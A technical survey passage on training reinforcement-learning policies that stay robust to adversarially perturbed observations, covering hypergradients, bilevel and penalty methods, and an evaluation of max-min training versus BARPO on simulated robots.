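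In the three-state example, the benefit of memory depends on what the agent knows. If it knows that it starts in $S_1$, it can move once and then stay, which gives a value of 100 instead of 60.7. If all three starts are equally likely and the agent sees only the adversary's observations, memory does not help. The adversary can show the same state throughout, and the agent remains equally likely to be in each state whatever it does, so it can do no better than always stay. But if the agent also sees its rewards, it can stay once and move only if it earns nothing, which gives 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other two states.

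An agent that sees the true state can need little memory. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the adversary may depart from the expected dynamics only a limited number of times, and the agent needs to remember only how many departures have occurred. Under observation attacks, the agent may need to remember its whole history of observations and actions. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion observation sequences after 30 steps. McMahan and colleagues can compute the best attack on a history-dependent policy in time polynomial in the size of the policy's table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the history.

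A compromise is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps such a controller's loss below a chosen threshold. In the basic version of this problem, the change cannot depend on the controller's memory. This assumption suits a drifted sensor, but an attacker who tracks that memory could do more damage.

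## Gradients through an adversary that responds to the policy

Each gradient step on the policy can change the adversary's best reply. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\nu^*(\theta)$ the adversary's best reply and $F$ the agent's objective. The gradient of $F(\theta,\nu^*(\theta))$, called the hypergradient, is the sum of a direct part, which treats the adversary as fixed, and a response part, which accounts for the change in $\nu^*$. In a max-min problem with a unique best reply, the response part is zero, so the designer can treat the adversary as fixed when computing each gradient. In a general bilevel problem, the response part may be larger than the direct part and have the opposite sign.

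### The envelope theorem

Let $W(\theta)=\min_\nu J(\theta,\nu)$ be the worst-case value, and let $\nu_0$ be the best reply to the policy with parameters $\theta_0$. If the policy changes and the adversary keeps using $\nu_0$, the agent's return is $J(\theta,\nu_0)$. An adversary that can adapt does at least as much damage, so $W(\theta)\le J(\theta,\nu_0)$, with equality at $\theta_0$. The difference $J(\theta,\nu_0)-W(\theta)$ therefore has its minimum at $\theta_0$. If both functions have gradients there, the gradient of the difference is zero, and

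$$\nabla W(\theta_0)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\nu_0)\big|_{\theta=\theta_0}.$$

*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves this version, the envelope theorem, and applies it to image generators that learn against an adversary network. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, guarantees that $W$ has a slope in every direction if the adversary's set of options is closed and bounded and the gradient of $J$ is continuous. It does not assume that $W$ has a gradient. When the best reply is unique, $W$ is differentiable, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes.

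For the car that steers inward with probability $q=0.9$, the worst adversary swaps the two sides. Freezing this adversary gives a value of $10(1-q)$ and a gradient of $-10$, which moves $q$ towards the robust solution at $1/2$. Freezing an honest adversary instead would give a gradient of $+10$, which would increase $q$ and make the policy more fragile.

### When several worst observations tie

At $q=1/2$, honest and swapped readings are equally bad for the car, and their gradients are $+10$ and $-10$. Following either gradient lowers the worst-case value $W$. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of $W$ in a given direction is the smallest of the tied replies' slopes in that direction.

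Following the gradient at only one of the tied observations can lower the worst-case value even when another direction would raise it. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and two observations tie for the lowest value, with gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. A small step of $h$ times $(3,1)$ raises the first value by $10h$ but lowers the second by $5h$, so the worst-case value falls. A step of $h$ times $(0,1)$ raises both values by $h$.

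*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used Danskin's theorem to argue that the gradient at any single worst-case perturbation is an improving direction. The two-parameter example contradicts this. The theorem implies that a step against such a gradient makes the worst case worse, but not that a step along it makes the worst case better. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the correction to Latorre and colleagues (2023), who approximate the best direction from several worst-case perturbations.

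That direction comes from the set of all weighted averages of the tied gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives this set as the generalised gradient in the convex case. Its shortest vector, here $(0,1)$, is the direction of steepest improvement. For the car at $q=1/2$ the set contains zero, which confirms that no small change helps. Exact ties are rare at a randomly chosen policy, but training tends to produce near-ties because raising the worst value eventually brings it level with the second worst.

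A KL penalty removes the ambiguity. Let $v_i(\theta)$ be the value when the agent sees observation $i$. The penalised adversary has a single best reply $\nu^*$, even when several values are equal, and the soft minimum has the gradient

$$\nabla\Big(-\tau\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-v_i/\tau}\Big)=\sum_i\nu^*_i\,\nabla v_i.$$

With an even prior, the tied example gives the direction $(0.5,1)$, and a small step along it raises one value and leaves the other unchanged to first order. The formula contains no derivative of $\nu^*$ because the agent's objective includes the adversary's penalty and the problem is still max-min.

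### When the agent's objective omits the penalty

Suppose instead that the agent maximises its plain expected value under attack, $U(\theta)=\sum_i\nu^*_i v_i$, while the adversary still pays the penalty. Differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla U=\sum_i\nu^*_i\nabla v_i+\sum_i v_i\nabla\nu^*_i.$$

To find $\nabla\nu^*_i$, take logarithms of the adversary's solution, $\ln\nu^*_i=\ln p_i-v_i/\tau-\ln Z$. Since $\nabla\ln Z=-\frac1\tau\sum_j\nu^*_j\nabla v_j$,

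$$\nabla\nu^*_i=-\frac{\nu^*_i}{\tau}\Big(\nabla v_i-\sum_j\nu^*_j\nabla v_j\Big).$$

The adversary moves probability away from observations whose values rise faster than average. Substituting this into the second sum turns it into a covariance under the adversary's distribution:

$$\nabla U=\mathbb E_{\nu^*}[\nabla v]-\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\nu^*}(v,\nabla v).$$

For example, two equally likely observations have values $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, with $\theta=0.45$ and $\tau=0.1$. The adversary shows the worse one with probability 0.73, so the gradient that ignores the adversary's response is $0.73-0.27=0.46$. The covariance between the values and their gradients is $-0.039$. Dividing it by $-\tau$ gives 0.39, which brings the full gradient to 0.86. The extra term arises because raising $\theta$ improves the worse observation and also makes the adversary choose it less often. The adversary's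 penalty falls at the same rate, 0.39, so an objective that includes the penalty has a gradient of 0.46.

The response behaves unevenly as the temperature falls:

| $\tau$ | Gradient without the response | Covariance correction | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.855 |
| 0.05 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.182 |
| 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 1.053 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

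As $\tau$ falls, the correction peaks at 0.45 near $\tau=0.065$ and then vanishes, because a strong adversary already shows the worse observation almost every time. However, at any temperature the correction is still 0.45 where the two values differ by about $1.5\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ therefore confines the correction to a narrower region around the tie, where the gradient changes faster. At $\tau=0.01$ the full gradient goes from 1.18 at $\theta=0.49$ to $-1.18$ at $\theta=0.51$, so a gradient method needs steps small enough not to jump across this interval. Errors in the estimated values are also divided by $\tau$ when they enter the covariance.

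The correction can reverse the sign of the gradient. If the worse observation stays at 0.45 and the other has a value of 0.65, the gradient with respect to the 0.65 is 0.12 without the adversary's response. The correction is $-0.21$, so the full gradient is $-0.09$. Raising the value of the less harmful observation makes the adversary show the worse one more often. The agent can therefore gain by responding badly to some observations, because this draws the adversary away from more harmful ones.

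Such decoys may be worth having if the penalty represents a real burden on an attacker, because the agent will then receive the plain return. If the penalty only smooths the problem or describes noise, the decoy relies on an assumption about the adversary and may fail against a stronger one. Including the penalty in the agent's objective avoids this reliance, since a soft minimum rises whenever any of its values does.

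Over many steps, each state the agent visits contributes a correction. Let $V(s,\hat s)$ be the plain value under attack, $V_\tau(s,\hat s)$ the value including penalties, and $d$ the discounted distribution of states under attack. Applying the policy-gradient theorem to the adversary gives a total response of

$$-\frac{1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\hat s\sim\nu^*}\big(V(s,\hat s),\,\nabla V_\tau(s,\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

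The gradient $\nabla V_\tau$ includes the policy's effect on all later steps, so estimating the correction requires more than the action probabilities in one state.

### Implicit differentiation

For a general inner objective $f(x,y)$, a designer can compute the response from the condition that $\nabla_yf$ is zero at the inner solution $y^*(x)$. Yang (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, a talk on joint work with Gao and Yuan, differentiates this condition with respect to $x$ and solves for the change in $y^*$. The result is

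$$\nabla F(x,y^*(x))=\nabla_xF-\nabla^2_{xy}f\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}f\big]^{-1}\nabla_yF.$$

In a max-min problem, $F=f$ and $\nabla_yF=0$, so the last term disappears. For the KL adversary in one state, the Hessian is diagonal with entries $\tau/\nu_i$. Its inverse, adjusted to keep the probabilities summing to 1, reproduces the covariance correction.

The derivation assumes that the inner objective is strongly convex, so that the solution is unique and the Hessian has an inverse. Discounted return is not convex in the policy. If the adversary is a network with rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves its function unchanged, so the Hessian has flat directions and no inverse. Even a small adversary network for Hopper, with 11 inputs, 11 outputs and two hidden layers of 64 units,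 has 5,643 parameters and a Hessian with 32 million entries. Iterative solvers avoid storing the matrix, but they still need second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from sampled trajectories. BARPO, a bilevel method for training robust policies, omits the second-order terms.

Under a hard limit, the worst observation may be at a corner of $B(s)$. A small change in the policy then usually leaves it there, so its derivative with respect to the policy is zero. If the policy keeps changing, at some point the worst observation jumps to a different corner. Nie, Li and Wen (2025) also warn, in *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, that constraints can make the inner solution non-differentiable.

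### Penalty methods

Second derivatives are unnecessary if the designer treats the inner problem as a penalty on the outer one. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, optimise both players' variables together and subtract $\lambda$ times the amount by which the inner player falls short of its best reply:

$$\max_{x,y}\ F(x,y)-\lambda\Big[f(x,y)-\min_{y'}f(x,y')\Big].$$

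If $F$ varies by at most $C$, choosing $\lambda\ge C/\delta$ keeps the inner shortfall below about $\delta$. The weight $\lambda$ enforces the adversary's optimality, while $\tau$ limits how far the adversary departs from the prior.

For the KL adversary in one state, the shortfall equals $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)$, and maximising over $\nu$ gives another KL adversary with temperature $\tau\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. A finite $\lambda$ therefore makes the adversary too weak. At $\lambda=1$ it simply follows the prior. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of the penalised problem is

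$$\mathbb E_{\nu_\lambda}[\nabla v]+\lambda\big(\mathbb E_{\nu^*}[\nabla v]-\mathbb E_{\nu_\lambda}[\nabla v]\big),$$

where $\nu_\lambda$ is the weakened adversary. The difference in brackets is small, and multiplying it by $\lambda$ approximates the covariance correction. In the example with values $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, the gradient is 0.824 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.852 at $\lambda=100$, compared with the exact 0.855. But $\lambda$ also multiplies any sampling error in the difference.

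Shen and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the penalised problem, where the gradient is zero, but this point need not be a global optimum. Reducing the squared gradient to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\lambda\epsilon^{-1}$ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. They tested the method on ten random leader–follower games with 100 states and five actions for each player. The leader received more reward than when both players followed their own gradients and ignored the other's response.

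The proof requires finitely many states and actions, smooth value functions and a sufficiently accurate inner solution. It also assumes that every state remains reachable whatever policy the inner player uses. A strongly convex regulariser, such as a KL penalty, makes the inner policy unique. A small grid with a tabular policy and a penalised adversary comes close to meeting these conditions. The convergence theorem does not apply to a neural policy with a continuous observation adversary, because the adversary can choose from infinitely many observations. The penalty can still be estimated.

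### Hypergradients without second derivatives

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024) avoid the Hessian by using the known form of the inner solution. An inner agent with an entropy bonus follows a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$. Differentiating its logarithm gives $\nabla\ln\pi=(\nabla Q-\nabla V)/\tau$. If the outer variable affects only the rewards, $\nabla Q$ and $\nabla V$ are expected discounted sums of reward gradients, which the designer can estimate from trajectories. For the KL adversary, the same calculation gives the covariance correction, with a minus sign because the adversary minimises.

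Yang's talk describes a test of whether accounting for the policy's response to the reward model helps in learning from human preferences, where the outer problem fits the reward model and the inner problem trains a policy on it. The method with the hypergradient, which includes this response, achieved higher returns in video games and robot simulations than the usual method, which alternates between the two problems and ignores the response. But its reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, compared with 85% for the alternating method. It is surprising that a reward model barely better than guessing would produce good policies, so the returns alone are not strong evidence that the method learned what people wanted.

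These results cover finite state and action spaces. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the approach to continuous spaces and to policy networks that cannot represent the Boltzmann policy exactly. Their method reduces the squared gradient norm to $\epsilon$, plus approximation errors, with about $\epsilon^{-1}$ outer updates and $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. The previous best, a penalty method, needed $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, which is 100 times as many at $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constant factors.

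Continuous observations are therefore no longer an obstacle in principle, but several of the remaining assumptions are hard to satisfy. The log-probability of every action must be bounded, which is possible for an adversary confined to an $\varepsilon$-ball but not for a Gaussian adversary on an unbounded space. The inner objective must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which its gradient can be small only near the optimal value. No general result shows that neural adversaries meet this condition. Finally, the Hessian must be invertible at each inner solution the algorithm uses, even though the algorithm never computes it. ReLU networks violate this assumption because they have flat directions.

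The formula also needs adapting because the outer variable in Saxena and colleagues' work changes the inner agent's rewards, whereas the parameters of an attacked policy change the transitions in the adversary's MDP as well. The expected sum of reward gradients must become a sum of policy-gradient terms, $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q_\tau(s,a)$, along attacked trajectories, where $Q_\tau$ includes the penalties at later steps.

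### Inner problems that are games

A designer may also want to tune something above both players, such as a reward term, while agent and adversary train against each other. The inner problem is then a zero-sum game. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, propose PANDA, a penalty method for this case. It measures the distance from equilibrium by the Nikaido–Isoda function,

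$$g(x,\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}J(x,\pi',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}J(x,\pi,\nu'),$$

which adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. In the regularised games they study, $g$ is zero only at the equilibrium. PANDA repeats three kinds of update:

1. Improve a separate best reply for each player.
2. Use these replies to estimate $g$, and move the players' main policies towards the solution of the penalised problem.
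3. After several rounds of these updates, change the outer variable $x$.

In one test, a sentinel had to catch an intruder on a grid while the designer adjusted the rewards to keep the sentinel out of restricted cells. Of the methods compared, PANDA produced the fewest visits to these cells on both 5-by-5 and 20-by-20 grids. On a smaller random game, a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$ left the players far from equilibrium, while weights of 4 and 10 brought them close to it. This fits the one-state calculation, in which the penalised adversary makes no effort at $\lambda=1$.

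PANDA needs about $\epsilon^{-1}$ outer updates and $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples. The sample count is cubic because penalty methods amplify sampling noise. The squared bias is of order $\lambda^{-2}$, and the sampling noise is of order $\lambda^2/B$ for a batch of $B$ trajectories. Reducing both to $\epsilon$ requires $\lambda\approx\epsilon^{-1/2}$ and $B\approx\epsilon^{-2}$. Each of the $\epsilon^{-1}$ updates uses a new batch of this size, which gives the $\epsilon^{-3}$ total.

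The theory assumes finite spaces, a table of probabilities for each player, a minimum probability for every action and the PL condition for the penalised objective. It also assumes that both players see the true state, which is false when the adversary perturbs observations. In the three-door example, where the max-min value is 2 and the min-max value is 2.5, $g$ is at least 0.5 for memoryless policies, so no penalty weight can bring it to zero.

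### Constrained inner problems

If an adversary's perturbations are limited in average size over a trajectory, its inner problem is constrained. This problem may have several optimal solutions, and the optimum may change abruptly as the agent's policy changes. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the outer objective using the inner policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns, rather than an exact inner solution. This objective is well defined even if the inner problem has many solutions.

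One way to differentiate through the inner training run is to replace each reward or constraint signal with a random one that has the same mean. If signals lie between $-1$ and $1$, for example, a reward of $0.5$ becomes $+2$ with probability $0.625$ and $-2$ with probability $0.375$. The outer variable affects the run only through these probabilities. The outer gradient can therefore be computed from how the probability of the whole run changes with the outer variable, without differentiating any inner update.

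The method needs about $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ at both levels. The guarantee also requires a policy that satisfies the constraint by a positive margin, which an observation adversary has if it can leave observations unchanged. A continuous observation adversary fails two other requirements, that the inner player has finitely many actions and that the outer variable does not affect the transitions. The method also requires a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, meaning that every change in the inner network's parameters changes its action probabilities. Networks with redundant parameters violate this.

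The rates of the algorithms compare as follows, without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Outer updates | Samples | Assumptions a neural policy with a continuous observation adversary violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | $\lambda\epsilon^{-1}$ | no bound | finite states and actions |
| Yang and colleagues, stochastic version | $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | finite states and actions |
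| Saxena and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | invertible inner Hessian; outer variable changes only rewards |
| PANDA | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | finite spaces; tabular policies; both players see the state |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | finite actions; fixed transitions; non-degenerate Fisher matrix |

The rate of Shen and colleagues is $\epsilon^{-1}$ for a fixed $\lambda$ and $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ if $\lambda$ grows as $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ to reduce the bias, so both figures appear in comparisons. None of these theorems covers the standard case of a neural policy under continuous observation attacks, so their rates are at most a guide to which methods are worth trying.

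### Inexact inner solutions

In practice, the adversary is never exactly optimal. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal inner solution can give a useless gradient. For instance, if the search returns an observation whose value does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient is zero and training stops, even though the value at a worse observation could still be improved. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to such searches, but reports that training with them works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives a partial justification. The gradient at a local optimum is correct for an adversary confined to that neighbourhood, so the update reduces the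 damage from the perturbation that the search found.

With a KL penalty, the error has a simple bound. Suppose the adversary's penalised objective is within $\delta$ of its minimum in one state, and each component of $\nabla v$ lies between $-G$ and $G$. The divergence from the exact adversary is then at most $\delta/\tau$, and by Pinsker's inequality the error in each component of the frozen-adversary gradient is at most

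$$G\sqrt{2\delta/\tau}.$$

For $\delta=0.001$, this is $0.14G$ at $\tau=0.1$ and $0.45G$ at $\tau=0.01$, so a stronger adversary requires a more accurate inner solution. The full gradient of plain return is even more sensitive to inner errors, because the covariance correction divides them by $\tau$ again.

Starting each inner search from the previous solution reduces computation. Yang and colleagues prove that a constant number of inner updates per outer update is enough for their model-based algorithm, which uses known transition probabilities. PANDA also reuses its previous solutions, and the number of inner updates it needs grows only logarithmically with $\lambda$.

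### Two learning speeds

Both players can learn at the same time, with the adversary learning faster, instead of solving the inner problem at each step. Saxena and colleagues list an iteration complexity of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ for a two-timescale method by Hong and colleagues (2023). PANDA also uses separate step sizes for its three kinds of variable.

The example with values $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ shows how large the difference in speed may have to be. Let the agent follow the frozen-adversary gradient at speed $a$, and let the adversary's probabilities approach their best reply at rate $b$. Near the tie, the agent's distance $z=\theta-1/2$ from the robust solution satisfies

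$$z''+b\,z'+\frac{ab}{\tau}\,z=0,$$

where primes denote derivatives with respect to training time. This is the equation of a damped spring. The players settle without oscillating only if $b\ge4a/\tau$, so the adversary must learn 40 times as fast as the agent at $\tau=0.1$ and 400 times as fast at $\tau=0.01$. A slower adversary makes the agent overshoot, a mild form of the endless cycle that alternating best replies produce for the car under a hard limit.

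An agent that treats the adversary as frozen follows $\mathbb E_{\nu^*}[\nabla v]$, which omits the response term however closely the adversary tracks its best reply. In a single-state problem, this is the gradient of the penalised value, even if the designer meant to maximise plain return. In a multi-step problem, it is the gradient of the penalised return only if the agent's value estimates include the adversary's future penalties, because the agent's actions affect which states it reaches and the penalties the adversary incurs there. If the estimates include only the agent's own rewards, the update is generally not the gradient of either the penalised or the plain return.

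## How a full-strength adversary distorts training, and weaker alternatives

In their paper on the tension between optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues compare ordinary training, which maximises the unperturbed value, with max-min training, which maximises the worst-case value. They study ISA-MDPs, where the same policy is best for both objectives. Even with exact gradients, either method can stop at a worse policy that is stationary, meaning no small change improves it. Li and colleagues argue that a full-strength adversary adds stationary policies with low returns, and that max-min training gets stuck at them.

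### A trap with two states

The example has two states and two actions, A and B. In state 1, A gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while B gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In state 2, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent stays there with probability 0.8 after A and 0.01 after B. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary may report either state to the agent. Since A is best in both states, the optimal policy chooses A whatever it observes, so attacks do not lower its value.

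Averaged over the two starting states, the policy values are 1.03 for always choosing A, 0.22 for choosing A only in state 2, −0.65 for always choosing B, and −2.09 for choosing A only in state 1. Giving up reward to reach state 2 is worthwhile only if the agent then stays, which requires choosing A there at least 78% of the time.

Ordinary training can therefore escape from "always B" in two stages. It first learns to choose A in state 2, which raises the value to 0.22, and then learns to choose A in state 1. An adversary blocks this route because the agent has to treat the two states differently along the way. By always reporting state 1, the adversary makes the agent use its state-1 probabilities everywhere. The worst-case value is then at most the value of choosing A with the same probability in both states:

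| Probability of A in both states | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.65 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

Any gradual path from "always B" to "always A" has to cross the low point at 0.34, so "always B" is a local maximum of the worst-case value. Li and colleagues find that about a third of starting policies end there. The value of "always B" is less than halfway from the worst policy's value to the best policy's.

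Li and colleagues also emphasise that the policies unharmed by attack form a set whose parts connect only at a single point, where the agent chooses A with probability 0.777 in both states. The obstacle is the dip at 0.34 rather than this point, because the value rises steadily as the agent passes through the point towards "always A". The example proves that such traps can exist, but does not show how common they are in larger problems.

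### What the convergence theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove that max-min training approaches a stationary policy. After $K$ updates, the average squared gradient of the worst-case value is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\nu}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the improvement still possible at the start, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, and $L$ bounds how fast the true gradient changes with the policy. The second term comes from an inexact adversary, whose error is at most $\delta$. It contains $L_{\theta\nu}$, which bounds how fast the policy gradient changes with the perturbation, and $\mu$, the curvature of the adversary's problem. More updates shrink only the first term. The theorem allows training to end at a poor stationary policy but does not prove that this happens.

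The proof assumes that sampled gradients are bounded, and that both the gradients and the agent's visiting frequencies change smoothly with the policy and the perturbation. It also assumes that the sampled objective is strongly convex in the perturbation, which rules out the ties and jumps that make the problem hard.

Strong convexity fails even in the simple case of a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in the observation. The sampled objective is the return multiplied by the action's log-probability. That log-probability is concave for this policy, so the objective is also concave when the return is positive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks and suggest weaker ones, such as the PL condition.

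Another theorem links robustness to the flatness of the value function around a stationary policy, which the paper associates with better generalisation. The theorem requires a step size of at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature. On a quadratic objective without noise, steps that large overshoot the optimum in every direction and the iterates never converge, so the theorem is unlikely to describe successful training.

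### Max-min training on simulated robots

Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method with PPO and report the median agent. They attacked it in six ways, including with two kinds of learned adversary:

| | Unperturbed return, ordinary / max-min | Lowest attacked return, ordinary / max-min | Relative loss, ordinary / max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 2,101 | 79 / 1,001 | 97% / 52% |
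| Walker2d | 4,662 / 2,095 | 336 / 1,270 | 93% / 39% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / 1,412 | −213 / 1,079 | 104% / 24% |
| Ant | 5,381 / 1,709 | −3,107 / 1,648 | 158% / 4% |

Max-min training lowered the unperturbed return by 32% to 72% and raised the lowest return under attack on every robot. The small relative losses under attack are less impressive than they look, because the agents' unperturbed returns were already low.

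Other methods found agents with higher returns both with and without attacks, so robustness does not require a sacrifice this large. The max-min agents are therefore far from the best policies even by the max-min criterion. This supports the explanation that the optimisation failed, though it does not show that traps like the one in the two-state problem are the cause.

The algorithm's details suggest another possible cause. For each recorded state and action, the inner search looks for the observation that most reduces PPO's clipped objective. This observation makes actions with positive advantages less likely and those with negative advantages more likely. The search can choose a different observation for each action the agent sampled, whereas a real adversary must choose the observation before the agent samples an action. The advantages also come from unperturbed trajectories, so they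 leave out the effect of later attacks.

This search can also weaken the learning signal. Suppose the recorded action lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy. The gradient with respect to the mean is then proportional to $z\,e^{-z^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at $z=1$, 0.03 at $z=3$ and zero at $z=0$. The search pushes good actions towards large $z$ and bad ones towards $z=0$, and the gradient shrinks in both cases. This could cause poor returns even if the true worst-case value had no traps.

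### An adversary that maximises the change in the policy

BARPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives the adversary a different goal. It no longer tries to lower the return and instead shows the observation that changes the action distribution most:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\pi_\theta,\nu_{\mathrm{KL}}),\qquad \nu_{\mathrm{KL}}(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

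BARPO uses the same inner search as SA regularisation, but it evaluates the PPO objective as if the agent had seen the false observation, rather than penalising the change in the action distribution. This trains the agent to prefer good actions even when its observation is false.

BARPO treats the false observation as fixed when it updates the policy. This omits a second-order term, which can matter because the two players have different objectives. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a penalty method to address it.

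In practice, they add the ordinary PPO objective, computed on true observations, to the attacked objective, which they weight by $\kappa$ = 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Training takes about twice as long as with ordinary PPO.

### The lower bound behind BARPO

To justify the new goal, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage from an adversary that does try to reduce the value. Suppose it takes $K$ gradient-descent steps on the value, starting from the true state. Let $\lambda$ be the largest curvature of the value within $B(s)$, and suppose no step size exceeds $1/(\lambda+\delta)$ for some $\delta>0$. If the resulting KL divergence is small, then

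$$V^\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\ \ge\ \frac{2\delta}{K\,\lambda_{\max}(F_s)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))\big)+O\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{3/2}\big).$$

The Fisher matrix $F_s$ measures how sharply the action distribution responds to small changes in the observation, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue.

In the proof, each descent step lowers the value by at least $\delta$ times the step's squared length. If the $K$ steps end at distance $r$ from the true state, their squared lengths sum to at least $r^2/K$, so the value falls by at least $\delta r^2/K$ in total. For small $r$, the KL divergence is at most about $\lambda_{\max}(F_s)\,r^2/2$, so this bound can be restated in terms of the divergence instead of the distance.

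The bound is usually small. Its leading term can't exceed $\delta r^2/K$, however sensitive the policy is. For Hopper, with 11 coordinates, a budget of 0.075 per coordinate and ten steps, this limit is about $0.006\,\delta$. A large $\delta$ would raise the bound, but it also requires small steps.

More seriously, the theorem applies to adversaries that descend the value, while BARPO's adversary maximises KL, and a large change in the policy need not be harmful. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 10 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. One false observation swaps the first two probabilities, which gives a KL divergence of 1.87 but leaves the expected value at 9.9. Another changes the probabilities to 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, which gives a divergence of only 0.18 but lowers the expected value to 8. BARPO's adversary picks the first observation because its divergence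 is larger.

### Which part accounts for the gain

The experiments test both adversaries with and without the ordinary objective. Each cell gives the unperturbed return followed by the lowest return under the six attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Max-min + ordinary objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
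| BARPO without ordinary objective | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO + ordinary objective | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
| SA | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

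Most of the improvement in return under attack comes from changing the adversary. Without the ordinary objective, BARPO's lowest return is two to three times that of max-min training on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 61% higher on Ant. The two are almost equal on Hopper. Adding the ordinary objective raises BARPO's unperturbed return, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant, but lowers its return under attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Adding the ordinary objective to max-min training is enough to restore the unperturbed return, but it affects robustness much less, except on Walker2d.

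The collapse of max-min training is clearest on Humanoid, a simulated robot whose observations consist of 348 numbers. Without an attack, max-min agents scored 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary training, 6,035 for max-min training with the ordinary objective and 6,615 for full BARPO. Li and colleagues tested this robot with only the four attacks that need less computation, so its worst-case return is less certain.

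SA is a useful comparison because it uses the same inner search as BARPO and also keeps the ordinary objective. Full BARPO's lowest return is higher than SA's on all four robots in the table, though by only 4% on Hopper. SA has the higher unperturbed return on Walker2d and Ant. Training the agent to act well on the most disruptive observation therefore appears to work better than penalising the disruption.

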